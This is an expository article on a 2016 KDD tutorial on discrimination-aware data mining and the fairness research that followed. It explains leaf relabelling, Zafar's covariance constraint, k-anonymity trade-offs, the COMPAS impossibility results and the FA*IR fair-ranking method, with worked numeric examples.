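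Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore apply massaging or preferential sampling within each programme. This improves on the tutorial's truck-driving test, which did not compare men and women with the same qualification. A lawyer or another expert must still decide whether the choice of programme is an acceptable explanation. If the university had steered women towards medicine, some of the 12 points would be discrimination too.

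### Changing the learning algorithm

A decision tree sorts people into groups called leaves and gives everyone in a leaf the same decision. In 2010, Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy proposed reversing the decision in some leaves to reduce discrimination with the least loss of accuracy. In the example on the tutorial's slides, the tree favours one group by 20 points. Changing one leaf from refusal to acceptance cuts this gap to 10 points but lowers accuracy by 15 points.

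Each leaf's effect is independent of the others, so choosing which leaves to relabel is a knapsack problem, like filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable objects. Changing every candidate leaf would remove 50 points of discrimination, but only 20 need to be removed. The program can therefore leave unchanged a set of leaves that accounts for up to 30 points, and it chooses the set that preserves the most accuracy. The problem is NP-complete, but simple approximations work well. The slides list this method under both in-processing and post-processing, since the relabelling happens after the tree has grown.

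Zafar and colleagues (2015) built the constraint into training itself. Their method works with models that draw a boundary between acceptance and refusal, such as logistic regression. It limits the covariance between the protected attribute z and a person's signed distance d from the boundary, which is positive on the side of acceptance:

|(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ)| ≤ c

Here N is the number of people, z̄ is the average of z, and a smaller c makes the constraint stricter. Training stays efficient, which would be hard to achieve by constraining selection rates directly, because those rates jump as people cross the boundary.

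The covariance depends on the groups' average distances from the decision boundary, not on how many people are on each side of it. If four men have distances of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four women have −1, −1, −1 and 3, both averages are zero and so is the covariance. But the model accepts three of the men and only one of the women, so a developer who uses the constraint still has to check the selection rates.

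Statistical parity, in which two groups receive favorable decisions at the same rate, doesn't guarantee fair treatment of individuals. A lender could approve men based on their finances and then approve the same share of women at random. *Fairness through awareness* (Dwork et al., 2012) instead requires that similar people receive similar decisions. The condition is D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), where d is the distance between two people, M(x) gives the probability of each decision for person x, and D is the difference between two such sets of probabilities. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, for example, their chances of getting a loan may differ by at most 0.1. This condition guarantees statistical parity only if the two groups are close together under d.

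Hajian and colleagues pointed out that the definition makes fairness depend on the distance d, which someone has to define. If d treats a gap in employment as a large difference, a lender can refuse many mothers and still satisfy the condition. They also noted that the method assigns decisions to a given set of people and cannot extend them to new applicants.

Zemel and colleagues (2013) tried to solve both problems by learning a new description of each person. Their program describes people by how strongly they resemble a set of prototypes, which it chooses so that the description hides group membership but keeps as much other information as possible. The program can also describe new applicants, and developers no longer have to write down a distance. This answers the practical objection better than the moral one, because learning a distance from data does not make it fair, especially if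 the program chose it partly to predict past decisions.

### Privacy and discrimination

The tutorial's main example of post-processing was a bank that publishes patterns extracted from its loan decisions. If the bank protects only privacy, it may publish a pattern covering 126 women whom it refused. This exposes nobody but could lead staff to refuse other women. If the bank protects only against discrimination, it may publish that it refused 41 veterinarians and that 40 of them had low salaries. Readers can then work out that one refused veterinarian had a high salary. According to the slides, anyone who knows a high-earning veterinarian can infer that the bank refused that person. This follows only if the data contain no other high-earning veterinarian, since the bank may have approved others.

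The usual protection is k-anonymity, which requires every count that someone can read or work out to be either zero or at least k. Hajian's thesis does this by adding k to the count of the broader pattern. With k = 8, the count of refused veterinarians rises from 41 to 49, and subtracting the narrower pattern's count gives nine people instead of one.

Changing the counts also changes the measured discrimination. In the census data, up to 40% of the discriminatory patterns in the anonymised set were new. In the German credit data, up to 94% of the original discriminatory patterns disappeared. The underlying records had not changed, so an auditor who sees only the anonymised patterns could overestimate or underestimate the discrimination.

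According to the slides, protecting against both privacy and discrimination risks reduces accuracy only slightly more than protecting against one. The thesis supports this, but mainly because either protection alone already reduced accuracy substantially. In the German credit data, a classifier built from the original patterns was 70% accurate, about the same as predicting good credit for everyone. With k = 10 and α = 1.2, accuracy was 58.3% with privacy protection alone, 57.2% with discrimination protection alone and 56.1% with both.

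Hajian and colleagues also warned that hiding sensitive information may hide discrimination. Hiding it also hampers prevention, because a bank that doesn't record ethnicity can't massage, reweigh or repair its data by ethnicity. Žliobaitė and Custers (2016) made the same point in the title of an article on data-driven decisions, which says that developers may need sensitive personal data to keep their models from discriminating.

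The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, partly reflects this argument. European data protection law generally prohibits processing data on ethnicity, religion or health. Article 10(5) of the Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers may do so only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would be inadequate, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

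### A later comparison

The tutorial gave post-processing the least attention, but its simplest form did best in a large later test. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on six datasets, including five from a US census survey with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each. They compared five pre-processing and in-processing methods with a procedure that takes the most accurate ordinary model and sets a different acceptance threshold for each group. Their fairness constraint was similar error rates across groups rather than statistical parity.

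On the census survey data, the thresholds matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness. The method of Zemel and colleagues, the only one from the tutorial in the test, could achieve a high level of fairness but lost a lot of accuracy in doing so. Cruz and Hardt classified it as pre-processing, although the tutorial had listed it under in-processing. One of the better in-processing methods took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

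Cruz and Hardt argued that earlier comparisons had often been unfair to thresholding. Researchers compared methods built on models of different quality, and they required exact equality from thresholding but only approximate equality from their own methods. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt took each constrained model and chose the group thresholds that maximized its accuracy, ignoring fairness. This "unprocessing" measured the underlying model's quality, so they could compare methods on equal terms.

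The first of these problems affects one of the tutorial's own sources. Feldman and colleagues reported higher accuracy than earlier methods at any given level of fairness. But even before any repair, their logistic regression was fairer and more accurate than the one in the earlier work, possibly because they had weighted the two outcomes equally. Some of the advantage therefore came from the model rather than the repair.

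Kamiran and Calders, who were working with statistical parity, had anticipated the later result in 2011. They described group-specific thresholds as a theoretical best that their own methods could only approach. They rejected such thresholds because the model would need each person's sex or ethnicity when making a decision, which could expose its user to legal liability. The 1991 ban on adjusting test scores also covers different cutoffs for different groups, so American employers cannot use the most accurate method in the comparison on hiring tests. Massaging and reweighing need the protected attribute only during training, which remains a good reason to consider them even if they reduce accuracy more.

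### Accuracy against biased labels

Every accuracy figure above compares predictions with recorded outcomes. If the records are biased, a model loses accuracy when it corrects them, which Hajian and colleagues called the "ground-truth problem". At the invented university, admitting both sexes at 20% in medicine and 40% in computer science would add 50 women and remove 50 men. A model that made exactly these corrections would disagree with 100 of the 2,000 recorded decisions and score 95%, while a model that copied the discrimination would score 100%.

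The loss of accuracy is real, however, when the labels record facts. The census labels record people's actual incomes, and the German credit labels record whether they repaid, so a less accurate model makes more mistakes about both. Kamiran and Calders acknowledged that insisting on accuracy is debatable when the labels are biased, but they kept it as their measure because any alternative would require assumptions about who had received the wrong label.

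One of the Bayesian methods that the tutorial surveyed, from Calders and Verwer (2010), treats the fair decision as a hidden variable and estimates it from the recorded decisions. It makes the disputed assumption that this variable is independent of sex, meaning that fair decisions would favour both sexes equally. Kamiran and Calders found their own methods clearly more accurate on the census data than the best result from that paper. But they measured accuracy against the recorded labels, so recovering fairer labels could not improve a method's score.

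## How the tutorial was used and what the data mining community did next

Most of the methods in the tutorial came from earlier publications, several of them at KDD. Pedreschi and colleagues presented rule mining there in 2008, Luong and colleagues nearest-neighbour testing in 2011, and Feldman and colleagues data repair in 2015. Hajian and colleagues cited all three papers and described their aim as a survey. At the end of the second deck, they thanked Toon Calders, Salvatore Ruggieri, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and others who had "more or less consciously" donated slides.

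Outside KDD, machine learning researchers had held workshops called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) since 2014, and the tutorial listed them among its resources. In 2018 the community around the workshops' organisers started its own conference, first called FAT* and now FAccT. A researcher who took up the subject after 2016 could therefore have come to it through the tutorial, the workshops or the conference.

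### Traces of use

Castillo gave a keynote based on the tutorial at the Dutch-Belgian Information Retrieval Workshop in Delft in November 2016. A University of São Paulo course site hosts both slide decks, and the computer scientist Niloy Ganguly reused Part III in a 2018 course. His version, *Fairness-aware data mining*, keeps the tutorial's title and order but adds algorithms for massaging and reweighing and an outline of the proof behind Feldman and colleagues' test.

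*Discrimination Discovery*, a lecture from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS), repeats many slides from Part II without naming the tutorial. The repeated material includes an aside that compares the German credit data to "Zachary's karate club for networks people", a small dataset that network researchers use constantly. The shared joke is better evidence of copying than a shared formula would be, because both decks could have taken a formula from the original papers.

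The lecture exists in two versions. The shorter one keeps the tutorial's faulty definition of α-protection. The longer one has a corrected definition on one slide but still has the faulty one on the next. Both repeat the mistakes about the German credit data.

Readers downloaded Hajian and colleagues' two-page paper 322 times in the year to 30 January 2025, according to its publisher, ACM. A recording of the tutorial, online since September 2016, had reached 2,406 views by September 2025 and 2,448 by April 2026. It gained about six views a month between those dates, compared with an average of 22 a month over its first nine years.

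These figures show that the material circulated, but they can't show that it led to later research. Citations can't show that either. In early 2025, the most recent works that ACM listed as citing the paper included a data-cleaning method, a study of bias in rankings, an article on software engineering education and one on whether companies are hoarding AI researchers. Judging by their titles, the last two probably cite the tutorial for the general point that algorithms can discriminate.

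Shared vocabulary is even weaker evidence that later work drew on the KDD tutorial. In *De-biasing Classifiers with Themis-ml*, a tutorial at the first FAT* conference, Bantilan (2018) taught a Python library for "discrimination discovery" and "fairness-aware" learning. Bantilan used the German credit data but misread its variable for sex, so the code counts 310 women and 690 men. Bantilan cited several papers that the KDD tutorial had also listed, but not the KDD tutorial itself. The library includes reject-option classification, which changes the decisions closest to the boundary in favour of the disadvantaged group. The KDD tutorial had listed this method but not taught it. Bantilan probably drew on the same literature independently.

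### Later fairness work at KDD

In 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues published *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* at KDD. They studied which defendants a court should detain before trial. If the court wants to prevent as much violent crime as possible with a given number of detentions, its best policy is to apply one risk threshold to everyone. If it must also satisfy statistical parity between racial groups, its best policy generally uses a different threshold for each group. The court then detains some people from one group while releasing people from another who are more likely to commit a violent crime.

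This is a stronger objection to discrimination prevention than a loss of accuracy on census data, because people are detained or harmed as a result. The objection depends on the risk estimates being equally reliable for both groups. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the estimates may exaggerate that group's risk, and using a single threshold carries that bias into the court's decisions.

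By 2019 the emphasis had shifted towards deployment. Bird, Hutchinson and colleagues taught a KDD tutorial on fairness-aware machine learning in practice, with case studies from technology companies. At the same conference, Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi described how LinkedIn reorders search results for recruiters so that the gender mix near the top resembles the mix among qualified candidates. In an online experiment, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled without a significant loss in the company's business measures. LinkedIn then released the system to all users of its recruiting product.

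Emre Kıcıman, one of the teachers of the 2019 tutorial, had taught another KDD tutorial with Castillo in 2017, on the limits of social media data. This connection does not show that the 2016 tutorial prompted the 2019 one. The subject also gained its own place in the KDD programme, and Castillo lists an invited talk at the conference's Responsible AI Day in Barcelona in 2024.

### COMPAS and unequal errors

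COMPAS, one of the examples in the tutorial, did not fit the tutorial's measures of discrimination. It is a commercial tool that uses a 137-question survey to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A month before the tutorial, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consider COMPAS scores. According to the slides by Hajian and colleagues, judges could not use the scores to make a sentence longer or shorter.

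In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS ratings in Broward County, Florida, with whether defendants reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. The slide gave both disparities as a factor of two, although the second is closer to 1.7.

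The measures in Part I could not capture this complaint because they don't account for whether the prediction behind a bad outcome was correct. The slides included the possibility that errors are concentrated in a minority, but only as a source of bias.

Hardt, Price and Srebro supplied the missing definitions in October 2016. Their criterion, equalized odds, requires a model to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. For COMPAS, this means that among people who will reoffend, the chance of a high-risk rating must be the same for every race, and likewise among people who won't. A weaker version, equal opportunity, applies only to people with the favourable outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. Zafar and colleagues, whose covariance constraint was covered in the tutorial, proposed similar conditions that month under the name "disparate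 mistreatment".

The same slide gave the tool's accuracy as about equal for Black and white defendants, at 63% and 59%. These figures are the share of defendants rated higher-risk who went on to reoffend, not overall accuracy. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended the tool by arguing that this share was similar for both groups. The slide therefore contained both sides of the dispute, and both sides' figures were correct.

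Within eleven weeks of the tutorial, two papers proved that both sides' standards usually can't be met together. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved it for risk scores in September 2016, and Chouldechova for high-or-low ratings in October. The example below shows why. Half the people in group A will reoffend, but only a fifth of those in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B with A's false positive rate |
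|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Rated high risk, will reoffend | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| Rated high risk, won't reoffend | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that are correct | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Share of reoffenders rated low risk | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 20% | 5% | 20% |

In the first two columns, a high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But a person who won't reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating in group A as in group B. In the last column, the tool removes that disparity by giving a high-risk rating to 12 more people in group B who won't reoffend. A high-risk rating then means an 80% chance of reoffending in group A and a 50% chance in group B.

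Chouldechova's proof rests on an identity that holds for any such tool:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, and PPV is the share of high-risk ratings that are correct. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different p, their false positive rates must differ unless the tool produces no false positives. In ProPublica's data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

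The conflict between statistical parity and accuracy is simpler, because even a tool that made no mistakes would rate 50% of group A and 20% of group B as high risk.

Hajian and colleagues had listed the lack of an agreed measure of fairness as a challenge for future research. The proofs showed that researchers couldn't solve this by building a model that satisfied every measure, so someone has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most in a given case. The number of definitions kept growing. *Defining and Designing Fair Algorithms*, a 2018 tutorial at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, described an "explosion of competing mathematical definitions" and found shortcomings in nearly all the prominent ones.

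### Fair rankings

The tutorial dealt mostly with yes-or-no decisions. Its list of future work included recommender systems and networks, but not ranking as a separate topic. All three teachers turned to ranking within a year. In 2017, Zehlike, Bonchi, Castillo, Hajian, Megahed and Baeza-Yates published *FA\*IR*, a method for choosing and ordering the top k candidates in a search.

FA*IR compares a ranking with one in which each position is filled by a biased coin flip that picks a protected candidate with probability p, the target share for the protected group. It checks the first position, the first two, and so on up to the first k. The ranking fails if, at any point, the probability of the coin producing that few protected candidates or fewer is at most α. With women as the protected group, p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the first three positions may all go to men, because the probability of three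 flips without a woman is 12.5%. For four flips it is only 6.25%, so the first four positions must include at least one woman. The first seven must include at least two, and the first nine at least three.

Repeating the check raises the chance of wrongly rejecting a fair ranking. A ranking of ten produced by fair coin flips would fail at least one check 12.9% of the time, not 10%, and the excess grows with the length of the list. FA*IR therefore uses a stricter cutoff for each check so that the overall chance of a wrong rejection is α.

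To build a ranking, the program keeps protected and other candidates in two lists, each ordered by score. It takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate from either list unless the minimum requires a protected one. This keeps each group in score order and places a lower-scoring candidate above a higher-scoring one only when the minimum requires it.

The test does not determine what p should be, and a low target makes it easy to pass. At p = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the first six positions can all go to men, even before the correction loosens the individual checks. A ranking also passes if the protected group gets far more places than its target. The program needs each candidate's group as an input when it ranks them, so American employers would face the same legal risk as with group-specific thresholds.

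FA*IR is the clearest continuation of the tutorial, since the same three people wrote it with others. This doesn't show that the tutorial led to FA*IR, because both may reflect what the group was already working on. FA*IR had 583 citations on Google Scholar by December 2024, according to Castillo. In 2020 Zehlike, Sühr and Castillo corrected its significance adjustment for the case of two protected groups, according to Castillo's page on algorithmic fairness. In 2022 the three of them published a paper with Baeza-Yates, Bonchi and Hajian that extended the method to several groups.

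### Recommendations and hiring

Bonchi and Castillo also took up the tutorial's suggestion to study networks and recommender systems. In *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (2022), Fabbri, Croci, Bonchi and Castillo simulated a social network that repeatedly suggests new contacts to its users. Users accept some suggestions, which changes the network and therefore the next round of suggestions. They varied the size of the minority, the recommendation algorithm, how users choose among suggestions, and homophily (people's tendency to connect with others in their own group).

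A minority with strong enough homophily gained a disproportionate share of exposure under every algorithm they tested, while one whose members mostly connected with the majority got too little. Homophily affected how fast the gap grew, and the minority's size affected how large it became. This would be hard to detect with the tutorial's methods, which test for bias in a fixed table of decisions, because the disparity builds up as each round of recommendations changes the data for the next. The result comes from a model of user behaviour, so it shows how such a gap can arise but not how large it is on any real platform.

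Castillo's more recent fairness work focuses on hiring. Castillo coordinates FINDHR, a European project on discrimination in algorithmic recruitment, which released a toolkit for policymakers, HR staff and software developers in 2025. Part of the work addresses the shortage of datasets and benchmarks that Hajian, Bonchi and Castillo had complained about in the tutorial. Castillo's publications include a 2025 paper on synthetic CVs for testing hiring tools and a 2026 article on asking people to donate real CVs to make hiring data more representative.

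*Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (Fabris, Rus and colleagues, 2025), which Castillo co-wrote, revisits the assumption behind FA*IR. A fair ranking controls where candidates appear on a recruiter's screen, but the recruiter still decides whom to shortlist. The study therefore examines the shortlists people produce from fair rankings and how interface design affects them.
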